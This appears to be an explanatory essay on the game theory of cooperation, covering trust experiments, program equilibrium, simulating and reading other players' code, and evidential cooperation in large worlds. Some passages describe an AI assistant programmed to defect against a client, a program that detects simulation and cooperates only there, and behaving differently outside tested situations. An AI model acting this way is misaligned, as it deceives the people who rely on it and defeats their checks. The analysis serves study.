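Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. In their helping experiment, about 1,300 people each had 10 pence and could give up part of it to help a supposed victim of unfair treatment. They knew only that helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, but they could check the exact cost before deciding. A partner, who also had 10 pence, then chose how much to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled that sum,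 and the helper decided what share to return.

Of the helpers, 78 per cent checked when their partner could not see whether they did, compared with 69 per cent when their partner could. Those who had not checked returned 48.7 per cent of the money and those who had returned 43.5 per cent, so not checking was a real but weak sign of trustworthiness.

Partners trusted helpers who had not checked only slightly more, entrusting them with 63.4 per cent of their money, compared with 60.6 per cent for those who had checked. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was larger and significant among partners who had understood the instructions well. In the full sample, the extra trust earned a helper less than half a penny after the money was tripled and the helper returned a share. This small reward may be why most people still checked while being observed. In Copenhagen, by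 contrast, openly avoiding information raised a player's earnings by nearly half.

Engeler and Raihani also let participants pay to punish a cheat. Participants again checked the cost less often when observed (54 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when unobserved), but partners did not place significantly more trust in those who punished without checking. People may avoid checking even when this does not make others trust them more.

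Observers also care whether generous people knew that generosity would benefit them. In Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, some subjects divided money without knowing that a trust game would follow. When their generosity was reliably revealed, others trusted them more than they trusted people whose generosity might have been calculated.

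### When ignorance leads to bad agreements

People who agree to help each other without knowing the cost may agree to help that costs more than it is worth. Learning the cost first avoids this, but also learning who will have to help can undo the agreement. Suppose that helping in Ann and Ben's pact costs 1 three times out of four and 9 otherwise. The average cost is then 3, the same as the benefit, so the pact is worth nothing if they sign it without knowing the cost. If they first learn the cost but not who will have to help, they can sign only when it is 1, and the pact is worth 0.75 to each. If they also learn who will have to help, that person refuses and the value is lost.

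Hoffman and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that citizens want a politician to estimate the likely deaths before starting a war, but not to work out how the war would affect her chances of re-election. In practice the two kinds of information often come together. Someone who investigates how much a project will cost may also learn that she will have to pay for it.

Cooperation in the envelope game can itself be wasteful. If the high temptation in the repeated example is 20 instead of 13, defecting in a high-temptation round gives the two players 10 in total, while cooperating gives them 4. Both would prefer defection if Player 2 received a suitable payment. Yet at w = 0.8, the relationship is still worth more than the average temptation, so cooperating without looking remains an equilibrium. Hoffman and colleagues argue that laws enforcing taboos, such as a ban on euthanasia,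 can be wasteful for a related reason. People who refuse even to consider the trade-off become more trusted, but the policy can leave society worse off.

Ann and Ben could instead sign early and excuse the helper when helping costs 9. This also yields 0.75 each, but only if the other party can verify the cost. Otherwise the helper will always claim that helping costs 9. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models when people judge cooperation by rigid rules and when they allow for circumstances, given that excuses are ambiguous. In the model, people contribute to a common project because it earns them trust later. The conditions for this do not depend on how much good the contribution does, so people can keep contributing even if it does no good.

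Observation may also discourage people from learning things they ought to know. Contrary to their expectation, Engeler and Raihani found that being seen by a partner did not make people more likely to check how badly a punishment would hurt its target. Among those who understood the instructions well, 75 per cent checked when unobserved and 64 per cent when observed.

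## Can players who meet once cooperate by predicting each other?

Players who meet only once cannot punish a defection in a later round. But a player who can predict the other's decision can respond to it without seeing it. In the running example, suppose Ben predicts whether Ann will cooperate and then does whatever he predicts she will do. His prediction is right with probability a, whichever move she makes.

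If Ann cooperates, she pays 1 and receives 3 with probability a, so she expects 3a − 1. If she defects, Ben cooperates only by mistake, so she expects 3(1 − a). Cooperating is better for her when

3a − 1 > 3 − 3a, or a > 2/3.

At 90 per cent accuracy, Ann expects 1.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. If Ben only tosses a coin, she expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting. Ben can make more errors in one direction than in the other, and Ann still does better by cooperating as long as his probability of cooperating is more than 1/3 higher when she cooperates than when she defects. Ben's cooperation is worth 3 to her, so a difference that large adds more than 3 × 1/3 = 1 to her expected payoff, and 1 is what she gives up by cooperating.

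The calculation assumes that Ben's prediction depends on something Ann controls, such as a program or a standing rule that she adopts before he acts. Her choice of rule then affects his move, so even causal decision theory favours a cooperative rule. If he instead guesses from her background, her choice is at most evidence of what he will do. The calculation also assumes that Ben makes the move he predicts Ann will make, although he would save 1 by defecting.

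### Programs that read each other

The second assumption is unnecessary if each player can read the other's strategy. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models players who submit computer programs to move for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit it, each gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects, and she gets at most 0. Her defection shows in the text of her program, so Ben's program can punish it in the same round.

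Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games played once. Programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the payoff the others can hold her to. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate while Ben's cooperates with 60 per cent probability, giving them average payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4 respectively. As in the repeated game, mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

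Exact matching is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on alternatives, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space in one program would make two such programs defect against each other. So would writing one of them as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though the rule is the same. The players must therefore agree on the exact text in advance, which is difficult if they write their programs separately.

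### Proof instead of comparison

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however its author wrote it. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that search for a logical proof that the other will cooperate with them, and defect if they find none. When two of these programs meet, each seems to need an answer about the other first. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the circle. For a program that meets its own copy, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) begins the argument from the program's definition, and the full argument runs as follows:

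1. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.
2. The program cooperates if there is a proof of P. The proof system can establish this from the program's text, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

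A real program can check only proofs up to some length. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if the two programs' limits are high enough, even when they differ. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

The argument also works with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none, defects against its own copy. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used this symmetry to determine what happens when such a program meets one that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Exchanging the two words turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. The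 program that needs proof of cooperation can't be exploited, so it defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues verified this result with proof-checking software.

### Simulating the other player

Proofs about complicated programs can be hard to find. A simpler idea is to simulate the other program and copy its move, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result.

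Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each time it runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. Ann's move might come about like this:

1. Ann's program draws 0.62, so it simulates Ben's.
2. The simulated copy of Ben's program draws 0.35, so it simulates Ann's.
3. This simulated copy of Ann's program draws 0.04, so it cooperates outright.
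4. The simulated copy of Ben's program copies that move and cooperates.
5. Ann's real program copies that move in turn and cooperates.

Ben's program does the same with its own random numbers. Every chain of simulations ends with a program that cooperates outright, and each program in the chain passes that move back, so both players always cooperate. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 here, and about 0.5 per cent of chains have more than 50. With ε = 0.01, the average rises to 99.

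If Ben instead submits a program that always defects, Ann's program cooperates 10 per cent of the time and otherwise copies his defection. He gets 0.3 on average instead of 2, and Ann loses 0.1. A larger ε would shorten the chains but make defection more attractive. Cooperating reduces Ben's payoff by 1, but it raises the chance that Ann's program cooperates by 1 − ε, which adds 3(1 − ε) to his payoff on average. He therefore does at least as well by cooperating as long as 1 − ε ≥ 1/3.

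This is the condition for cooperation in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor δ. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation adds a round. He shows that strategies for other repeated two-player games can also become programs for a single meeting.

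Players do not have to use the same method. According to Filan's interview, the simulating program also cooperates with one that searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate". Such a proof is easy to find because the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies the other's move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes these programs along with a stricter one, which also requires proof that the other would probably defect against an unconditional defector. Unlike the simulating program, the stricter one can therefore take advantage of players who cooperate with everyone.

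Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates two others and ε is 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 more, so the process may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of random numbers. The shared source allows all the simulations to stop at the same depth. Without it, such programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

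### Players who are only partly visible

People cannot read each other's minds like program texts, but they sometimes reveal their intentions by accident. In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's model of "translucent players", each player intends to make a certain move, and the other player may notice if she switches to another. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a player whose partner senses her guilt when she decides to defect.

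Suppose that Ann and Ben both intend to cooperate. If Ann switches to defection, Ben notices with probability t and defects too. Switching gives her an expected payoff of 3(1 − t) instead of 2, so she has no reason to switch if t is at least 1/3. Ben needs less skill than the predictor who had to be right two-thirds of the time, because Ben never mistakes a cooperator for a defector. In both cases, cooperation holds only if defecting lowers the probability that the other player cooperates by at least 1/3.

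Visibility is less useful if Ann doubts Ben's intentions. Suppose she thinks he intends to cooperate with probability r, and he notices a defection with probability t. For her to cooperate, r × t must be at least 1/3. When r is 1/2, he must notice a defection at least 2/3 of the time. When r is below 1/3, even perfect visibility is not enough, because she thinks he will probably defect anyway.

Capraro and Halpern show that a model of translucent players can reproduce many regularities in how people behave in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. But in typical experiments subjects play anonymously over computers, so nobody could notice a change of mind. The 2016 version of *Translucent Players* argues that people bring expectations from everyday life, in which they are partly transparent. If so, subjects in these experiments cooperate because they mistakenly feel visible, and their cooperation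 gives little evidence about how well people can read one another.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial visibility among eight programs, using the payoffs of the running example. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the signal made it likely enough that the opponent was a program it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, from 0 to 1.

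With signals based on how the programs behaved, and programs that required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached full cooperation. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 0.14 for these signals and 0.07 for signals based on how similar the programs' texts were. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

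The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and a few outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer to that problem, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. They leave open whether more transparency helps in general, because a program that receives different information may behave differently.

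### When only one player can be read

Now suppose Ben can read Ann's procedure perfectly but she cannot read his. She cannot respond to his choice, so he has a causal reason to defect whatever he predicts she will do. Ann expects this and defects as well. Each gets 0, however accurate Ben's prediction is.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They say a player has undetectable deviations if he can change what his program does without changing what the other player observes. In any equilibrium without randomisation, such a player must make the best reply to the other's move. In the prisoner's dilemma that means defecting, so the other player defects too.

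Better prediction by Ben would not help, and neither would telling Ann what he has predicted. She needs to be able to respond to a defection by him, and there are two ways to make this possible:

- **Ann sees Ben's rule.** Before she settles on her own procedure, Ben binds himself publicly to copy what he predicts. She then gets 2 by adopting a cooperative procedure and 0 by adopting an uncooperative one. If his predictions are imperfect, she needs them to be right more than two-thirds of the time.
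- **Ann sees Ben's move.** She acts second and adopts the rule of copying him. Ben reads this rule, so he knows that he will get 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

In the first case, Ann must be able to see the whole rule, including any way for Ben to override it at the last moment. Tests may not reveal an override because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player who knows which situations the other has tested can behave differently in all the rest. A public rule also gives Ben bargaining power. He could promise to cooperate only 40 per cent of the time if Ann always cooperates, which would give her 0.2 and him 2.6. If both players make such commitments, the commitments may be incompatible.

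One-sided prediction is enough when only the player being predicted is tempted to cheat. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. For $7,000, she can run the assistant's program in a test environment and learn exactly what it will do.

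Alice walks away if she cannot test the assistant. If she can, there is an equilibrium in which the company programs the assistant to defect 7 per cent of the time, and Alice pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant blindly. The test saves her $100,000 in 7 per cent of cases, an average of $7,000, which is its price. Defecting earns the company $150,000 in the one case in six when she does not test, an average of $25,000, which is also what it earns by cooperating. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

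As in the inspection game, a cheaper test makes defection rarer without changing how often Alice tests. If the test costs more than $20,000, she does better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that both players can gain from simulation, if it is cheap enough, in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is distrust of the player who can be simulated. The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class because they assume that the simulator always makes her best reply, and in that game her best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

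Simulation can also destroy cooperation. In another of their examples, two people could start a business worth 100 to each. One would keep his profit in a password-protected account, and the other would go to jail if she guessed the password wrong. If she can easily simulate how he chooses a password, she can steal his money. He therefore refuses to start the business, and neither earns the 100.

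Reading a program may bring little benefit if the program randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) uses a trust game in which each player gets 20 if they cooperate, but if the second player betrays the first, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Suppose she can learn only the probability of betrayal, and doing so doesn't reduce her payoff. She gains on average by trusting him if that probability is below one in six, so he can set it just below that and leave her with almost nothing. Now suppose she can also trust him partially, in which case each gets 10 if he cooperates, but she loses 25 and he gains 25 if he betrays her. She will switch to partial trust once the probability exceeds 2/17, so he does best to keep it at about that level (12 per cent), which leaves her with about 6 on average.

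### Can players verify the procedure?

The main objection to these models is that real players can rarely verify which procedure the other will run. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that a player might show a false program or alter the real one afterwards. A program might also detect that it is in a simulation and cooperate only there. Many players do not want others to read their programs, since that would expose trade secrets.

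Contests between programs suggest that reading an opponent's source code is difficult even when the code is genuine. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Oesterheld told Filan that, as he remembered it, many programs in an early contest searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

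One reply is that people already make conditional commitments that others can check. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each party's promise depends on the other's, and shops' promises to match any lower price. Price-matching makes it pointless for a rival to undercut the shop, which can keep prices at the monopoly level. But contracts depend on courts, and price-matching depends on customers who report lower prices. These commitments work because someone can observe defection, so they do not show that two players could cooperate by prediction alone.

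Another reply, from Oesterheld to Filan, is that institutions are partly readable. Governments have constitutions and published laws, and an outsider can learn how their officials tend to behave. Some policies, such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists, resemble lines of a program. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell used such institutions to motivate their work on readable players.

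Verification does not have to be perfect either. In the running example, a player who replaces her cooperative program with a defecting one ends up worse off if the other player has more than a one-third chance of detecting the switch before he moves, provided he doesn't raise false alarms. But this must be his chance of catching someone who is trying to hide the switch, which may be much lower than his chance of noticing an honest player's change of mind.

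## Can correlated decisions replace monitoring?

Programs that read each other can cooperate because each responds to what it reads. Some philosophers and game theorists think that players can cooperate without any contact. Suppose Ann plays the running example once with a near-copy of herself in another room, who has the same memories and habits of thought. Neither will learn what the other did, so nobody can punish a defection. But Ann can be almost certain that the copy will decide as she does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. One of the main disputes in decision theory is whether this gives Ann a reason to cooperate.

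### The case for each choice

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. There, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if he predicted that she would leave the $1,000. Lewis thought she should take both, since her choice cannot change what is already in the box. In the dilemma, the copy's choice takes the place of the prediction.

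On this view, Ann should defect. She can't affect whether the copy cooperates, so defecting leaves her 1 better off, as in any one-shot dilemma. Causal decision theorists admit that people who cooperate with their copies end up richer than people who defect against theirs. They answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that each would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

Evidential decision theorists object to assigning the copy the same chance of cooperating whatever Ann does. They think Ann should expect her copy to make the same choice she does, so the tempting outcome, in which she defects and the copy cooperates, is almost impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 through what he called superrationality. He argued that two rational thinkers facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose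 the better of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. His argument rests on shared rationality, whereas an evidential decision theorist accepts any reason for thinking that the two choices will match.

Each side faces an awkward case. Arif Ahmed described one against causal decision theory in 2014. A player must choose between two bets on the statement that the past would cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins 10 if the statement is true and loses 1 if it is false. The second wins 1 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. She can't change the past, and the first bet does better in either event, so causal decision theory seems to favour it. Yet everyone who takes it loses 1, while everyone who takes the second bet wins 1.

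Suppose that a gene causes both heart disease and a love of coffee, and that coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of a higher risk of heart disease, but giving it up would not reduce the risk. Evidential decision theorists usually reply that a person who notices her craving already has this evidence, so drinking the coffee gives her no more.

### How much correlation is enough?

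Real players are rarely copies of one another. Ann's perceived influence, d, is how much more probable she thinks Ben's cooperation is if she cooperates than if she defects. The word "influence" is only a convenience, since nobody claims that Ann's choice has an effect on Ben's. By the evidential standard, the condition is the same as when Ben predicts her decision. Cooperating is better when

3d > 1, or d > 1/3.

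| Chance that Ben cooperates if Ann does | Chance that he cooperates if she defects | d | Ann's payoff from cooperating | Ann's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact copy) | 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 1.85 | 2.1 |

Ann's best choice depends only on the difference between the two chances. In the second row she should cooperate even though Ben is as likely to defect as to cooperate, and in the last row she should defect even though he will probably cooperate.

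Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, list partners for whom d should get steadily smaller: a copy given shoes of another colour, a copy made a year ago, an identical twin, a random human and a random intelligent being. The different shoes should hardly reduce d, but nobody has a good way to estimate d for a random human.

### Christiano's three reasons

The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a one-off dilemma. He imagines two civilisations that see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One player from each civilisation either cooperates, which carries a 1 per cent risk of her own death, or defects, which exposes the other player to a 2 per cent risk of death. She might cooperate out of kindness, because she cares whether the other player lives. She might also cooperate because their decisions are correlated,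 if the two of them think alike. The third reason is reciprocity, which requires the other player to predict her decision and respond to it, as in the models of players who read each other.

In the running example, let k be the value Ann puts on each unit that Ben receives. Split d into c, the part due to similar reasoning, and r, the part due to Ben's prediction of her. She should then cooperate, roughly, when

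k + c + r > 1/3.

With k = 0.1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.15, none of the three reasons would be enough alone, but together they are. (The sum leaves out a small correction, because a kind Ann also minds a little that Ben loses 1 when he cooperates.) In practice, c and r are hard to separate, because someone whose habits come from years of dealing with people like Ann is in a sense already predicting her.

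Christiano thinks that between strangers c is probably above zero but may be extremely small, and that r requires better prediction than people can manage today. The reasons can also strengthen one another. Suppose Ben can tell only that Ann is one of 100 people who tend to overthink things. If she cooperates, he has slightly more reason to trust her and the other 99. A selfish Ann gains almost nothing from this, but if she cares about the other 99 as much as about herself, she can count the whole effect. Christiano considers this treatment of Ben's ignorance the shakiest step in his argument.

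### Cooperation in a large world

A very small correlation might still matter if Ann shares it with a great many players. Oesterheld proposed this idea in 2017, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone on Earth can observe or reach, and may be infinite, so it may contain vast numbers of agents who face choices like Ann's. She can't affect them, but her decision is weak evidence about what each of them will do. Their decisions matter to her if she cares about what happens where they are, for example because she wants less suffering everywhere.

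These agents will want different things, so they could gain from trade. A civilisation that wants to preserve species may save nearly all those within its reach and still have resources left. Those resources would do little more for its own aim but might greatly advance another agent's.

Chi and Aldred illustrate the argument with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including the player, share her values. The rest want things to which she is indifferent. Each agent can defect, which produces $1 worth of what that agent values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth and spreads it evenly over what all million agents value. A cooperator's $3 therefore contains 3 cents for the player's own values. Her decision raises the probability that another agent decides likewise by 0.002 if the agent shares her values and by 0.001 if not. The expected benefit to her values is then as follows:

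| | If she defects | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| From her own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| From the 9,999 others who share her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| From the 990,000 who do not | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Influence over like-minded agents counts against cooperation here. When one of them cooperates instead of defecting, the player's values receive 3 cents instead of a dollar. When an agent with different values does so, they receive 3 cents instead of nothing. Let s be her influence on each agent who shares her values and o her influence on each of the others. She should cooperate if

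0.97 × (1 + 9,999s) < 0.03 × 990,000 × o.

When the population is so large that her own dollar hardly matters, this condition becomes that s is less than about 3.1 times o. The two-player threshold of 1/3 arises in the same way. In that game, the only player who shares Ann's interests is Ann herself, and her influence over herself is 1, so her influence over Ben must be more than 1/3.

The size of s and o hardly matters if there are enough agents. If both were 100 times smaller, defecting would yield $1.20 and cooperating $0.33, but with 100 times as many agents as well, defecting would again yield $21 and cooperating $30. However, in this model, agents who share a rare value do better by defecting if there are fewer than about 1,000 of them in the million, because too little of everyone else's cooperation reaches them.

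Christiano derives a more general condition, in which a player can care about others to any degree. Let C be her influence over a randomly chosen player and K how much she cares about that player's payoff. With benefits three times the cost, she should cooperate if

3 × (average of C) × (average of K) > average of (C × K).

If influence and care are independent, the average of C × K is the product of the two averages, and cooperation is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when a player's influence falls mostly on the players she cares about most. A large world therefore adds much less for someone who cares mainly about herself and people very like her.

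### Why nobody needs to watch

A player in a repeated game can gain from defecting secretly because the other players can't punish a defection they don't see. Under ECL, secrecy doesn't help her in the same way, because her own choice is her evidence about what similar players do. If she makes an exception because nobody will notice, she should expect similar players to be making the same exception. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a companion piece to the explainer, contrasts this with the usual kind of acausal trade, in which each side wants to verify that the other is cooperating.

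A player also doesn't have to help the same agents who help her. In another of Chi and Aldred's examples, A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can help each other. But if all three know that they reason alike, A can see her choice as keeping or giving, and expect C to see it the same way. She gets $1 if everyone keeps and $7 if everyone gives.

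Without monitoring, cooperators cannot exclude free riders. They can only guess which values are common among agents who reason as they do, and promote those values. An agent who never thinks about correlation may share some of these values and so benefit without contributing.

### Which compromise?

When agents have only two options, it is clear what cooperating means. Agents who could divide their resources among many aims have to settle on a division without communicating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which players don't know who the others are. Each player has a type, meaning her values and circumstances, and forms beliefs about how common the other types are. In a large world, what she produces for herself is negligible. A compromise benefits her type if the gains she expects from other types' cooperation exceed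 the losses from her own type's cooperation, with each gain or loss weighted by how common she thinks the cooperating type is.

Suppose each of two types can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other values. If Ann thinks a share p of players belong to the other type, she expects to gain 3p and lose 1 − p per player from the compromise, so she wants it when p is above 1/4. Members of each type may take their own existence as a sign that their type is common, so both types could think the other is too rare to be worth helping.

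The gains can shrink quickly even before that point. In one of Treutlein's examples, the value of resources rises with their square root. If each type believes that half of all players are of the other type, the best symmetric compromise gives each type 41 per cent more value than no compromise. The gain is about 5 per cent if that share is a quarter, and 0.6 per cent if it is a tenth. As the share falls, each type expects fewer players to help it and also receives less from each of them. The decline is slower with logarithmic returns.

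Treutlein proves that unless all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some player could gain without another losing. Agreeing on the weights is difficult. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It follows from plausible axioms, so players who cannot communicate might each choose it independently. But they never bargain, so it is unclear what "without an agreement" means. Some groups might also do better by leaving the general compromise and forming their own.

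Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium to describe players who treat their own actions as evidence. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action is best given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies if Ann expects Ben to cooperate and also believes that if she defected, he would too. Mutual defection qualifies as well. Treutlein proves a folk theorem that any outcome that is better for some players than an ordinary equilibrium, and worse for none, is a dependency equilibrium. Players whose decisions are correlated therefore still face the problem of choosing among equilibria, as they do in repeated games.

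They may also disagree about how strong the correlation is. Suppose Ann thinks her influence on Ben is 0.5, but Ben thinks his influence on her is only 0.3. He will not give up 1 for a 0.3 higher chance of receiving 3. If Ann can instead give up 1.3 so that he receives 3.9, he expects 1.17 in return for his 1, and she expects 1.5 in return for her 1.3. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for joint policies of this kind, which each player expects to gain from under their own beliefs. To find one, Ann must estimate how much influence Ben thinks he has, which is harder than estimating her own.

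### Is the correlation of the right kind?

The case for ECL depends on the ratio of s to o, and critics doubt that the ratio is low enough. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In Chi and Aldred's model, doubling s to 0.004 reverses the result, so that defecting yields $41 and cooperating $31. DiGiovanni thinks his argument applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced ones too. He published the essay some time after writing it, and has said that it "basically holds up". Jim made the same case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), but he no longer fully endorses that essay and says that DiGiovanni makes the case better.

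The upbringing or style of thought that gave Ann her values may also have shaped how she decides, so values and decisions may be correlated. The players most like her, her near-copies elsewhere in the universe, share both her values and her way of deciding.

Chi and Aldred reply that good reasoning tends to converge. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents will find it whatever their goals, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. People with very different values already accept the same decision theory. The choice can also be stated without mentioning anyone's values, as whether to commit to helping others who reason this way. This makes it plausible that o is above zero, but it doesn't show that o is at least a third of s, and nobody has measured o or s. Chi and Aldred call the ratio highly contested, and only one of them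 gives a personal view, that it is favourable enough.

A related worry is that small differences destroy correlation. Suppose two players reason through the same series of steps, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that they diverge, after which their choices are unrelated. Then d is 0.95 raised to the number of steps, which is below 1/3 after 22 steps. Two people who reason their way to a decision from slightly different starting points could easily differ that much. In a very large world, this loss is harmless if it reduces s and o in the same proportion. But if players whose values differ from Ann's face 22 more such steps than players who share her values, the ratio between s and o passes the critical level.

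Ann may also be unable to use all the influence she has. Suppose she gives to charity out of kindness, and this is good evidence that many similar people give. If she instead gives because her giving would be evidence that they give, she is reasoning in a way that most of them are not, so her decision is weaker evidence of theirs. Chi and Aldred therefore expect a player's usable influence to extend only to others who take such correlations seriously, who may be a small share of the people similar to that player.

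### Correlations that nobody can check

Martín Soto raises a problem that would remain even between very capable players. Suppose Alice and Bob each know the other's program but can't work out what it will do. Alice notices that the programs look alike and concludes that they will probably act alike. Her d describes her beliefs, since each program will make one particular move. Someone with different rules of thumb could reach a different d from the same two programs.

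Experience normally corrects such differences, but it does so poorly here. In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment to encourage cooperation, but drops the idea because she predicts that Bob would respond badly. Bob had considered the same possibility and expected to respond well. They fail to cooperate, and neither finds out who was wrong, because Alice never made the commitment. In the running example, a player who defects because she thinks d is 0.2 never learns what the other player would have done had she cooperated. In a large world, she doesn't even learn what the others did.

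Talking may not settle how Alice's choice depends on what Bob does. If Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says a certain word, Bob still has to judge what a program that prints such an announcement would do if he said the word, and if he didn't. Alice could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, but she learns from this only if she can see the result, and random moves can also disrupt cooperation that was already working.

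An evidential decision theorist can accept all of this. Ann can apply the rule 3d > 1 to her own beliefs whether or not Ben shares them. But the disagreement threatens the gain from cooperating, which both players get only if each believes that the correlation is strong enough. Soto is mildly optimistic about very capable agents, because the methods that predict mathematical facts well may be similar everywhere, and agents who use similar methods would tend to agree about correlations too. He estimates a 20 per cent chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate because of such disagreement, assuming that coordination is all they want.

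## How does learning weaken cooperation that rests on correlation?

When Ann cooperates because Ben thinks as she does, her reason depends partly on not knowing what he has chosen. Once she knows, her own choice no longer gives her evidence about his.

Suppose Ann and Ben play the running example once. Both follow evidential decision theory, and each has a perceived influence d of 0.5 over the other. Ann thinks Ben is 75 per cent likely to cooperate if she does and 25 per cent likely if she defects. She expects 1.25 from cooperating and 0.75 from defecting, so she cooperates. Ben cooperates for the same reason, and each gets 2.

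Suppose Ann learns faster than Ben and finds out what he has chosen before she chooses. She is then certain of his choice whether she cooperates or defects, so her d falls to 0. She therefore defects whatever he has chosen, and saves 1. If Ben foresees this, his choice is no longer evidence about hers, so he defects too.

| | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither learns the other's choice | 2 | 2 |
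| Ann learns Ben's choice and he does not expect it | 3 | −1 |
| Ann learns Ben's choice and he expects it | 0 | 0 |

Learning faster benefits Ann only if Ben doesn't expect it. If he does, they each lose 2. The example is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that Ann can't commit in advance to ignoring what she learns.

### Suspicion and rumour

Cooperation can fail even if Ann learns nothing. Suppose Ben cannot see whether she has learned his choice, and thinks that she has with probability q. She will defect whatever he does if she has, and his influence on her is still 0.5 if she hasn't, so his overall influence is 0.5(1 − q). He cooperates only if this is above 1/3, which requires q to be below 1/3. At q = 0.4 he defects, and Ann, who can work this out, defects as well. As in the mutual-aid pact, the opportunity to look in secret is enough to prevent cooperation. Players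 who are more alike can cooperate despite more suspicion. If Ben faces an exact copy of himself, he cooperates as long as q is below 2/3.

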